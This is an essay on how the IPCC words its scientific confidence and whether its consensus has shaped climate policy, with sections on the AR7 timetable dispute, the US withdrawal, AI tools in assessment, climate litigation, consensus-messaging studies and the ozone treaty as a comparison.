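### How the IPCC words its confidence

Since its third assessment report in 2001, the IPCC has used calibrated uncertainty language, in which fixed words stand for stated degrees of confidence or probability. Without it, one author's "probably" might mean 55% and another's 95%.

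One scale expresses probability. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "extremely likely" at least 95%, "very likely" at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. "About as likely as not" means 33 to 66%. Matching terms cover low probabilities, such as "very unlikely" for at most 10%.

Authors use a second scale, from very low to very high confidence, when they cannot put a number on the odds. They judge how much good evidence exists and how well it agrees. A few consistent studies might earn medium confidence, and a large body of them high confidence. Both scales depend on the author team's judgement, so a stated 90% is usually a considered opinion rather than the output of a formula.

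The panel's conclusion about human influence on warming shows the language at work over six assessments.

| Year | What the IPCC concluded | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming fitted the models but could still be natural, and firm detection was unlikely for a decade or more | None |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate" | None |
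| 2001 | Greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years | Likely (then 66–90%) |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century | Very likely (over 90%) |
| 2013 | Human influence was the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-twentieth century | Extremely likely (at least 95%) |
| 2021 | Human influence had warmed the atmosphere, oceans and land | "Unequivocal" |

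The IPCC's confidence rises steadily, but its claim changes too. In 1995 it said only that a human influence was visible, and from 2001 it said that greenhouse gases accounted for most of the warming. In 2021 it used the word "unequivocal" for a more modest claim than the one from 2001, that humans have warmed the planet. Its best estimate in the same report was that humans had caused 1.07°C of warming since the late nineteenth century, practically all of the warming observed.

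The 1995 sentence was the hardest to agree on. Edwards and Schneider explain in *The 1995 IPCC Report* that the US government still officially opposed binding emission targets, arguing that the science was too uncertain, so a finding of human influence threatened the basis of its policy. At the approval meeting in Madrid, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the finding, and delegates argued at length over the adjective before settling on "discernible".

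Benjamin Santer, the chapter's lead author, then revised it to answer comments and match the summary. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused him in the Wall Street Journal of corrupting the review. The IPCC's leaders replied that its rules had required the changes. Outsiders unfamiliar with the procedure could easily mistake an author's routine revisions for political interference.

### What approval buys, and what it costs

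Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues observe in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that negotiators at the UN climate talks, who also decide by consensus, do not usually question an approved summary. They can argue about money and targets without first arguing about whether the planet is warming.

Officials also learn by taking part. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, told Agrawala that because the panel was intergovernmental, many bureaucrats had learned about the problem and become more willing to negotiate. This is one diplomat's recollection, though he was well placed to judge. His account resembles the process Haas described, in which experts change officials' beliefs about their country's interests.

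The procedure is slow. The main reports have come out every five to eight years. The IPCC has responded to charges of political influence with increasingly detailed rules, which Skodvin says have made the work more complicated and time-consuming. Authors must also stop adding new research some months before they finish. That delay matters little for a trend that unfolds over decades, but much more for a subject where the evidence changes every year.

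Governments also remove findings from the summaries. At the Berlin session of 2014, they cut figures from the mitigation summary that grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had grown. Several large developing countries feared that such groupings would be used against them in the treaty talks. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Much as Sarewitz would predict, the dispute was over what the figures implied about responsibility, and nobody had shown them to be wrong.

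Government involvement also exposes the panel to contradictory complaints. Hulme and De Pryck report in *Why the Need for This Book?* that some environmental activists find its assessments too cautious, while other critics call its treatment of the science too politicised.

### Does the search for consensus make the reports too cautious?

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared the IPCC's earlier projections with what later happened and found that the misses were mostly underestimates. Global temperature had risen about as projected. Sea level had risen faster, by about 3.3 millimetres a year in satellite records from 1993 to 2006, against a central projection of less than 2. Arctic sea ice had also shrunk faster than in the models.

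"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" proposes that scientists tend to favor less dramatic conclusions. It argues that scientists value restraint and dispassion, so they ask for stronger evidence before endorsing an alarming result than a mild one. If so, the bias begins with the scientists and would exist even if no diplomat edited the text.

Brysse and colleagues' account of scientists' habits plausibly explains the pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive and doesn't rule out other explanations. They examined a few quantities, and the sea-level record they relied on was short enough that natural variation could explain part of the gap. An underestimate can also come from a model that leaves out a process rather than from scientists' reluctance.

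Sea level in the 2007 report is the best-documented case. The IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. The top of the range in the 2001 report had been 88 centimetres, so a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that the danger had shrunk. Satellites had recently shown glaciers speeding up, but existing models could not reproduce this, and the IPCC decided that the published literature gave no sound basis for a number. It said so in the summary and added that larger values could not be ruled out.

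In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill, Agrawala and a colleague criticised this way of handling the problem. They argued that policymakers remember an agreed numerical range but forget the caveat beside it. When experts can agree only on what their models cover, consensus favours those findings, even if the worst outcomes lie outside the models. They wanted the IPCC to give disagreements and poorly understood risks as much prominence as the central estimate.

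Defenders of caution answer that one false alarm hurts a panel more than several understatements. The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts, for example, stated that the Himalayan glaciers could very probably disappear by 2035, a claim that came from a campaign group's report and had no scientific basis. The IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010, and opponents used that single passage to attack the whole assessment. Skodvin adds a reason for presenting a united front, since visible disagreement among experts can weaken public confidence in them and give policymakers a justification for delay.

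This defence explains why a panel would protect its reputation, but an engineer deciding the height of a sea wall also needs to know the unlikely high figure. A report can meet both needs by giving the likely range and the high figure and labelling each clearly. In 2021 the IPCC gave likely ranges for sea level rise that reached about one metre by 2100, and stated separately, with low confidence, that very high emissions could bring a rise approaching two metres. Oppenheimer and colleagues had asked for something close to this fourteen years earlier.

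### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Until recently governments argued mainly about the content of the reports, but in the seventh assessment they have been unable to agree on when the reports should appear. The Paris Agreement's second global stocktake, a formal review of collective progress, ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three working group reports by 2028 so that the stocktake can use them. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted this timeline, saying that authors and reviewers need more time for rigorous work and that haste would shut out countries with fewer experts.

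The objection has some substance. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, less than three years before the technical phase of the stocktake closes in June 2028. By October 2026 the delegates had reduced their proposals to four schedules. Two would complete all three reports in 2028, and the others would run into 2029. Even under the two faster schedules, only the report on physical science would appear before June 2028. But a delay would also suit governments that do not want a new assessment of mitigation to be available during the stocktake, and we cannot tell from their stated reasons whether this is their motive.

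Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments at the October meeting in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on the timetable. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session and called the outcome a "profound disappointment". The delegates also did not agree on a budget, and the panel faced running out of approved funds at the end of the year.

A resumed online session agreed a budget for 2027 on 4 December 2026 but postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. In Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the panel's upbeat press release "misleading" because the work would continue only "under very difficult conditions". Skea had warned in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the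 end of 2026. By that reckoning, the countries that wanted a later date have largely won without a vote. Requiring every government's consent gives them all a share in the result, but it also allows a few to delay the report.

### The American withdrawal

The United States, which had proposed an intergovernmental panel, decided to leave it. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop taking part in or supporting 66 international bodies, including the IPCC (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). The panel has no formal exit procedure, since any member of the UN or the WMO may take part, so a government leaves by no longer participating.

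The United States had already begun to withdraw from the IPCC's work. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal reports that in March 2025 the country missed a plenary session for the first time since 1988. NASA ended its contract to run the support unit for the mitigation group, and the government nominated no authors for the seventh assessment. Other organisations nominated American scientists instead, and 55 of the chosen authors work at US institutions. Universities and charities have been raising money for their travel.

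The loss of US funding is more serious. The United States has given about $67 million, roughly 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history and more than four times as much as the European Union, the next-largest direct contributor. In 2025 the United States gave nothing. Other countries made up the difference when the first Trump administration cut US payments in 2017, but by October 2025 the IPCC was warning of an "accelerating decline" in overall contributions.

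The scientific work can continue without the US government, but the political value of its approval is harder to replace, because a government is committed to a text only if its delegates helped approve it. American negotiators under a later president would inherit summaries that their country never agreed to, although nobody will have weakened those summaries at the US government's request.

### AI tools in the assessment

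The sixth assessment drew on tens of thousands of papers and ran to around 8,000 pages, so AI is an obvious aid. Buck and colleagues, who include Oliver Geden, a vice-chair of the mitigation group, consider using it to find studies, draft the synthesis and answer readers' questions. In thought experiments, they sketch four futures that differ in how much people trust AI and how much of the work it does, but they do not test how well any system performs these tasks.

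They expect the main difficulty to be political. An AI system that summarises the literature well may still weaken the panel if governments no longer see the result as the work of experts and delegates they sent. Interest groups could run the same papers through their own systems and publish rival "shadow" assessments. A chatbot may also give two officials slightly different answers to the same question about thawing permafrost, whereas the approved summary gives everyone the same words.

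The tools could also make the process fairer. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers who were not native English speakers needed 91% more time to read a paper in English. Better translation would help them take part as authors and reviewers. Better translation might also ease the review burden that several governments give as their reason for wanting later deadlines. But any policy on AI needs the consent of every member government in plenary, and the plenary has failed to agree on a publication date since 2024.

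## Did the IPCC's reports lead to climate policy?

Several of the IPCC's best-known reports came out a year or two before major decisions on climate change, and many accounts treat the reports as the cause.

| IPCC report | Decision that followed | What governments agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment, 1990 | UN climate convention, 1992 | Regular reporting, and a non-binding aim for industrialised countries to return emissions to 1990 levels |
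| Second assessment, 1995 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Binding cuts for industrialised countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012 |
| Fourth assessment, 2007 | Copenhagen summit, 2009 | No binding targets, but a political accord that recognised 2°C as a limit |
| Fifth assessment, 2013–14 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | A shared limit of well below 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C, and pledges that each country sets for itself |
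| Special report on 1.5°C, 2018 | National net-zero targets, mostly from 2019 | Emissions no larger than removals, typically by 2050, in some countries by law |

Governments signed the climate convention in June 1992, three years before the IPCC first attributed any of the observed warming to humans. The panel was already certain in 1990 that emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, so governments acted on that agreed mechanism and a forecast of warming. They wrote into the convention that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious damage.

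The convention also required little sacrifice from them. In *The Emergence of Climate Change as a Global Problem*, a review of the historical literature, Allan calls it a weak agreement that set up a negotiating forum. If only steps that require a sacrifice count as action, Kyoto is the first entry in the table that qualifies.

In April 1995 governments agreed in Berlin to negotiate emission limits for industrialised countries, which led to the Kyoto Protocol. The IPCC approved its sentence on a "discernible" human influence on the climate only that November, so the finding did not prompt the talks. It probably helped later. In July 1996 the American delegation cited the new assessment when it first backed binding targets, which the United States had previously opposed. A year later the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty without commitments from developing countries, and the United States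 never ratified Kyoto. The senators objected mainly to how the treaty would share out the costs.

The usual sequence leaves out the third assessment, of 2001. Two months after the panel approved its stronger finding on human influence, President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto. He cited harm to the American economy, the exemption for China and India, and the incomplete state of the science. His administration then asked the US National Academies to check the IPCC's work. The Academies broadly confirmed it in June 2001, but Bush did not change his position on Kyoto, so scientific doubt was not the main obstacle in this case.

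By 2007 the IPCC's stated confidence that humans had caused most of the recent warming had risen above 90%, but the Copenhagen summit two years later set no binding targets because key countries refused them. The summit's accord included a 2°C limit, which European governments had adopted in 1996 and the IPCC had not recommended.

### The report on 1.5°C

The 1.5°C target was a political demand before scientists had studied it closely. Small island states, which are especially exposed to rising seas, had campaigned for it since before Copenhagen. *Impact of scientific research on the international climate regime* (Alcamo, Olhoff and Höhne, 2025) recounts that governments agreed at Cancún in 2010 to limit warming to 2°C, and to 1.5°C "if possible". From 2013 to 2015, negotiators discussed the long-term goal with scientists in meetings called the Structured Expert Dialogue. Governments then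 put 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement and asked the IPCC to report by 2018 on the effects of that much warming and how the world could stay within the limit.

The request was more specific than the IPCC was used to, and there was little research to assess, as Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist point out in *Part V* of De Pryck and Hulme's 2022 book on the panel. A paper in Livingston's doctoral thesis, *Climate Science for Policy?* (2018), is aptly titled "Taking Science by Surprise". Researchers had to produce many of the scenarios because governments had asked for them, which is the reverse of the linear model, where science comes first.

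The report's most influential result was that net carbon dioxide emissions would need to reach zero around 2050 to keep warming close to 1.5°C. Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, as the IPCC had emphasised in 2013, so the temperature stops rising only when net emissions reach zero. In 2018 the panel estimated that people could emit about 580 billion tonnes more and still have an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. At the 2018 rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, they would use up this allowance in 14 years. If emissions instead fell to zero in a straight line, they would average half that rate, and the allowance would last almost 28 years, until about 2045. The IPCC's scenarios also allowed for other gases and for removing carbon dioxide from the air. In those that kept warming close to the limit, net emissions fell by about 45%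 between 2010 and 2030 and reached zero around 2050.

Britain put such a date into law. In April 2018 a British minister announced that the government would seek advice on its long-term target once the IPCC had reported. The report appeared in October, and a week later the government wrote to its statutory advisers, the Committee on Climate Change. In May 2019 the committee recommended net zero by 2050, and in June Parliament adopted that target in place of the existing 80% cut. This is about as clear a path from an IPCC report to a binding rule as anyone can document. But the minister's announcement came before the report, so the report affected the content and timing of a decision the government already wanted to consider.

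Other evidence suggests that the report accelerated an existing trend. In 2017, a year before the report, Sweden legislated for net zero by 2045. The Paris Agreement had already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. School strikes and the falling cost of wind and solar power also made ambitious targets easier to adopt in 2019, and nobody has separated their effect from the report's.

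At the UN summit in Katowice in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and proposed only to "note" it. None of them had blocked approval of its summary two months earlier. A government can evidently approve a summary's wording and still resist when others want to treat the findings as a reason to do more.

Lidskog and Sundqvist criticise the report because many of its scenarios depended on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, in which power stations burn plant material and bury the carbon dioxide. Nobody had tested this on a large scale, and there had been little political debate about it. The IPCC says that its work is "policy-relevant" and never prescriptive, but Lidskog and Sundqvist argue that readers will assume the panel recommends a technology that appears in so many scenarios. Their criticism also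 implies that the scenarios influence which policies officials consider, even if no treaty follows.

The UN Environment Programme's annual *Emissions Gap Report* is a useful comparison because governments do not approve it line by line. Since 2010 it has added up countries' pledges and compared the total with the emissions that would keep warming within the agreed limits. In surveys at UN summits between 2016 and 2023, 50 to 85% of the delegates who replied said they had used it in negotiations, and 26 to 72% said they had used it to prepare their country's pledge. Alcamo and colleagues acknowledge that only 12 to 82 delegates answered each year, and delegates who valued the report were probably more likely to reply. They also say they can't tell whether the reports narrowed the gap, which remains large, because they don't know what would have happened without them. The surveys suggest that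 negotiators will use a timely assessment even if their governments have not formally approved it.

### How findings became legal grounds

A court can use a scientific report to decide whether a government has met a legal duty, but without such a duty the report cannot oblige the government to cut emissions. IPCC findings are well suited to use in court because a government finds it awkward to dispute a summary that its own delegates approved.

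In 2013 the Dutch foundation Urgenda and almost 900 citizens sued the Netherlands, relying on a range of emissions cuts in the IPCC's 2007 mitigation report. In scenarios with a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 2°C, developed countries as a group cut their emissions to 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020. Existing Dutch policy would have achieved a cut of 17% at most. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25%. The Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, basing the duty on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not contest the climate science but argued that politicians should choose the target.

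The range was only partly a scientific finding, because the studies behind it had to assume how to divide the effort between rich and poor countries. Governments had repeatedly cited it in UN climate decisions, so the judges could treat it as common ground. The IPCC had described what happened in a set of scenarios, and the courts used the bottom of the range as a legal minimum. The ruling led the state to restrict coal power. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, although the pandemic contributed to the fall.

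In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, which the UN General Assembly had requested at Vanuatu's urging. The judges had met IPCC scientists before the hearings, and they treated the panel's reports as the best available science on the causes and consequences of climate change. They concluded unanimously that states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that breaches its obligations may owe reparations. They also treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement because governments had moved towards it in later decisions. The opinion is not binding, but lawyers can cite it in national courts.

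In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court in 2007 rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases, because the agency's reasons had no basis in science. In December 2009 the agency found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare (EPA 2009). The technical document supporting this endangerment finding summarised the major assessments of the IPCC, the US Global Change Research Program and the National Research Council. The finding became the basis for federal limits on emissions from cars and led to similar findings for power stations and oil and gas facilities.

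Opponents quickly attacked EPA's reliance on the IPCC. In early 2010, the State of Texas complained in its *Petition for Reconsideration* that EPA's administrator had "outsourced the actual scientific study" to outside organisations, and cited recent revelations about the IPCC's conduct and reliability. A federal appeals court rejected this kind of argument in 2012, saying that EPA did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it considered a scientific question.

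The Trump administration proposed to rescind the endangerment finding in August 2025. It argued partly that the science was too uncertain, citing a report by five outside scientists recruited by the Department of Energy. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a federal court ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law requiring advisory committees to have open meetings, open records and a fair balance of views. President Trump called climate change "a giant scam" when he announced the repeal, which EPA completed in February without the sections that disputed the science, as Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*.

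The final rule is based on legal arguments instead. EPA (2026) argues that the best reading of the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. It also argues that the Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter, and that regulating them is costly and futile. Manufacturers no longer have to measure, control or report these emissions. In *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* (2026), Julie McNamara of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, disputes that science is no longer part of the case, and calls the decision deceptive about the science as well as wrong about the statute.

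The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026 (Chemnick, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*, 2026). Twenty-four states, a dozen cities and counties, and several health and environmental groups are challenging it, and the case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, 2026). If the courts accept EPA's main argument, later administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the Act either.

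EPA's lawyers evidently preferred defending a reading of the statute to attacking climate science, so the consensus seems to have limited the arguments that the agency was willing to make in court. But a later president could still remove the rule without having to refute the evidence that had supported it under an earlier one.

### Telling people that scientists agree

Scientific consensus might also affect policy through voters. In surveys, people in many countries underestimate how much climate scientists agree, and psychologists have tested whether correcting this mistake changes what people want governments to do. According to the "gateway belief" theory, people who learn of the agreement become more convinced that climate change is real and more worried about it, and then more willing to support action.

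*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015) reports an American experiment in which 1,104 people answered the same questions before and after seeing a message about the consensus. Their average estimate of the share of scientists who agree rose from 67% to 80%, and their average belief in climate change rose from 73 to 77 on a scale from 0 to 100. Part of these increases could come from answering the same questions twice, because people can guess what the researchers hope to see.

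The broadest test is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 10,527 people online and divided them at random into three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read this too, along with a statement that 88% of scientists agree it is a crisis. The control group read neither. Before the experiment, participants underestimated the 97% figure by about 12 percentage points on average, ranging from under 8 points in the German sample to 21 in the Chinese one.

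The effects of the 97% message appear below as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
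| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 means that the average reader of the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group. For support for public action, the figure is about 51%, where 50% would mean no effect. Većkalov and colleagues describe this as weak evidence against a direct effect, since the data were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no such effect as if it had one. Also telling readers that scientists regard climate change as a crisis did not increase their belief in a crisis, worry or support for action.

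The message did not backfire among sceptics. People on the political right and those with little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mainly because their initial estimates were less accurate.

Participants were mostly urban, and 68% had a degree, so they do not represent their countries. Samples ranged from 634 people in Germany to nine in Lebanon. A few lines of text may matter less than decades of news coverage, and some American studies have found small effects on support for policy. But an earlier analysis that combined many experiments also found that climate messages did not increase support for action. Većkalov and colleagues conclude that a single message is not enough to change people's views on major policies. Any large effect of the IPCC on policy has therefore probably come through officials, negotiators and judges more than through voters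 who learned that scientists agree.

### The dispute over cause and effect

In a 1998 article that Lidskog and Sundqvist summarise, Agrawala made a strong case for the panel's influence on both the political process and its outcomes. He argued that the IPCC shaped the process by creating public concern about climate change and keeping it alive, and that neither the 1992 convention nor the Kyoto Protocol would have been possible without the IPCC. He saw indirect evidence of this influence in the many lobby groups that the fossil fuel industry paid to look for weaknesses in the reports.

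The lobbying shows that the companies thought the reports mattered, though companies can misjudge what moves governments. The claim about the treaties is harder to reconcile with Agrawala's own view that climate science was as ready for a treaty in 1985 as ozone science was. According to Allan, Agrawala blamed the delay on politics, because cutting emissions meant restructuring the energy sector and nobody had yet done the preparation needed for developing countries to take part. If the panel was indispensable, it was because it brought governments into the discussion, as Jean Ripert's recollection of the convention talks also suggests.

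The sociologist Reiner Grundmann replied in 2006 that so many things besides knowledge affect climate policy that it is hard to tell cause from effect. Kari De Pryck went further in 2018, arguing that people assert a one-way influence of the assessments on policy more often than they show it, and that belief in this influence is part of the IPCC's self-image. Lidskog and Sundqvist agree with both, and call the familiar pairing of each report with the next climate agreement far too simple.

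Their doubts are well founded, because nearly every row of the table has rival explanations. In Allan's summary, the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky thought that scientific knowledge alone could not explain why climate change reached the political agenda in the late 1980s. He pointed to a small group of scientists who publicised the findings, to wider environmental worries after the discovery of the ozone hole, and to the North American heatwave and drought of 1988. Allan also cites Hart and Victor, who argue that when a political opportunity opens, advocates often use knowledge that scientists have had for some time. A report can therefore be useful in a negotiation that it did not cause.

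The timing of the reports is also partly deliberate. Governments commissioned the 1.5°C report to inform their next pledges, and the dispute over the seventh assessment is about whether it will be ready for a stocktake in 2028. If governments schedule assessments to precede decisions, reports will tend to come out before summits even if they have no influence on them.

The historian Joshua Howe argues in *Behind the Curve* (2014) that putting science first delayed political action. In his account, from the 1950s onwards scientists and later environmentalists expected better knowledge to force governments to act, so they campaigned mainly for more research and a stronger consensus. This made the science a natural target for opponents of action. Questions of fairness and of who should give up what, which atmospheric research could not answer, received less attention.

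According to Hecht and Tirpak, senior advisers to the first President Bush remained unconvinced around 1990 that the evidence for warming "justified the cost of mitigation". Uncertainty gave them a respectable reason to resist targets they thought too expensive. In *The Power of Scientific Knowledge* (2012), Grundmann and Nico Stehr say that the hope of solving climate policy through scientific consensus "has failed spectacularly". They say geophysical research left three questions open: which energy technologies to develop, which policies the public would support and how to reconcile the interests of rich and poor countries.

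Howe's argument also has a weakness, because it is unclear what politics could have come before the science. In 1975 nobody could see or feel the warming from carbon dioxide, so without scientists there would have been nothing to campaign about. Opponents who lost the argument over science also had other arguments ready, as the Senate showed in 1997 and the EPA in 2026. Putting science first probably delayed action somewhat, but nobody can say by how much, since every country that dealt with climate change drew on the same research and panel.

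### Counting citations

Some researchers have tried to measure climate science's influence directly by counting how often policy documents cite scientific papers. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2022), in *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?*, searched a database of almost 800,000 policy documents and found 10,846 whose titles or short descriptions mentioned climate change or global warming.

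These documents cited fairly recent work. The papers they cited were 5.8 years old on average, compared with 6.7 years for those cited in policy documents in general. The climate papers that officials and think tanks cited had also received three to six times as many citations from other scientists as the papers they did not cite. The number of documents peaked around the summits in Copenhagen and Paris. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that policy documents had cited only 1.2% of 191,276 climate papers, but the figure for research in general was below 0.5%.

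Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that these counts have limits. The database treats almost anything written for or by policymakers as a policy document, including the IPCC's own reports, which cited more climate papers than any other source. A citation also does not mean agreement. The Heartland Institute, an American think tank known for disputing climate science, cited nearly 13,000 climate papers, more than the UK government or the World Health Organization. Citations also become rarer as documents get closer to a decision, and the final legal text usually has none, so a law that resulted entirely from the IPCC's work could have no citations to count. The study is good evidence that research circulates widely among the organisations that advise governments, but it cannot show whether their advice changed what governments did.

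### The version that fits the climate record

The history of climate policy clearly refutes one of the four versions of the claim, that scientific consensus is sufficient for action. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 and ended its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles in 2026, despite ample scientific agreement both times.

The claim that consensus is necessary is harder to judge because it depends on what scientists have to agree about. If they must agree that the damage has begun and that humans are causing it, the claim is false, since governments signed the convention and opened the Kyoto talks before the IPCC had said so. If they only have to agree on the basic mechanism and the rough size of the threat, the claim could still be true. But scientists had reached that agreement by 1979, well before the IPCC existed, so it doesn't show that a consensus institution is necessary.

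The modest claim that consensus makes action more likely or faster fits the evidence best. The strongest support comes from Britain and the Netherlands rather than from the treaties. A British government that was already willing to reconsider its emissions target used the consensus to set a date for it. In the Netherlands, judges already had a legal duty to apply, and they relied on the consensus to decide how large an emissions cut it required. The consensus was useful to institutions that could turn it into an obligation. It had much less effect where no such institution existed or where a new government wanted to remove the obligation.

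It remains unclear whether the IPCC has helped rival states reach agreement. Negotiators who have approved the same summary of the science may well find it easier to bargain, but the IPCC has existed throughout the period of climate diplomacy, so there are no climate talks without it to use as a comparison. The United States and China, the two largest emitters, have also never both accepted binding emissions cuts under a climate treaty. The Kyoto Protocol set none for China, and the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target.

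## Have governments acted without a consensus, or failed to act with one?

Ozone depletion, pandemics and species loss are useful comparisons with climate change because they differed in how much scientists agreed and in how governments responded.

The answer depends on what counts as consensus, as it does for climate change. A strict standard requires specialists to accept direct evidence of the danger and its cause, while a looser one requires only that they agree on the mechanism and the rough size of the threat.

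### Ozone: from hypothesis to treaty

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause cancer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy this ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents because they are stable, non-toxic and do not burn. Their stability lets them drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. In 1973 two other researchers had suggested that chlorine there could set off a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for decades.

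The United States acted at home while the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone was still in dispute. In 1977 Congress authorised the EPA to regulate any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. Richard Benedick, who later became the chief American negotiator on ozone, describes this as a deliberately low threshold in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). A partial ban on CFC spray cans followed. It cost little because companies could sell pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and butane cans instead (Grundmann, *Ozone and climate governance*, 2018). Many consumers had already stopped buying CFC sprays.

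Other governments were slower to act. In 1981 an international assessment estimated that continued emissions at the 1974 rate could destroy up to about 15% of the ozone layer by the mid-21st century, according to Ravishankara, Newman and colleagues. No treaty limits followed. The European Community, home to several of the largest producers, led the opposition to controls. Benedick recalls finding an official Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC manufacturer.

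In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no binding limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen about 40% since the 1960s. Most scientists did not believe this, according to the National Academies' *The Ozone Layer and Ultraviolet Radiation*, because existing theory had not predicted it. Benedick says that satellite data had not revealed the drop because the computers treated readings so far below the models' range as errors.

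### What scientists knew when governments signed

The next assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, came out in 1986. About 150 scientists of various nationalities had worked for more than a year on its three volumes and nearly 1,100 pages. It reported that levels of the two main CFCs in the air had almost doubled within a decade, and projected that emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually thin the ozone layer by about 9%. Its sponsors included the European Commission and the German research ministry as well as American agencies and the UN, so European negotiators could not easily dismiss it as an American case for controls.

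Formal talks on limits opened in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Under the protocol, industrialised countries would halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century and freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

By then specialists broadly agreed that CFCs were accumulating and reaching the stratosphere, and that the chlorine they released could destroy ozone, but they did not agree that ozone loss had begun. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically significant loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The few ground-level readings of ultraviolet radiation had fallen rather than risen. The models' predictions changed each time scientists refined them. Mills concluded in *The Ozone Issue*, a review written soon after the Vienna Convention, that the human effect on ozone was probably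 smaller than first feared.

According to the essay *Depleting the ozone layer*, some scientists suspected that dust from the El Chichón volcano or a change in the winds had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, although most of the evidence, which was uncertain, pointed to CFCs. The physicist Art Hobson says the hole had no effect on the Montreal negotiations. Grundmann thinks it made the problem seem urgent and focused policymakers' attention on it. Both could be right, since negotiators may have worried about the hole but left it out of their formal arguments.

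While delegates were finishing their work in Montreal, an expedition was measuring the chemistry of the ozone hole from balloons, satellites and two aircraft. Its preliminary results, announced about two weeks after the signing, showed high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had also declined over the populated Northern Hemisphere between 1969 and 1986.

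Benedick says the panel implicated CFCs "beyond dispute". Grundmann objects that it established the worldwide decline in ozone without a consensus on the cause. T. S. Clarkson, a New Zealand meteorologist, took a position in between, writing at the time that the panel's report had gone a long way towards clarifying how chlorine affected ozone. Whichever of them is right, the strongest evidence came after governments had agreed to halve their use of CFCs.

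### How the panels tightened the limits

The new findings showed that halving CFC use was not enough. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone, but the seasonal ozone collapse began once chlorine passed about 2 parts per billion. By the late 1980s it was at 3 and rising. Because CFCs last for decades, halving emissions would slow the build-up but would not bring the level back down to 2.

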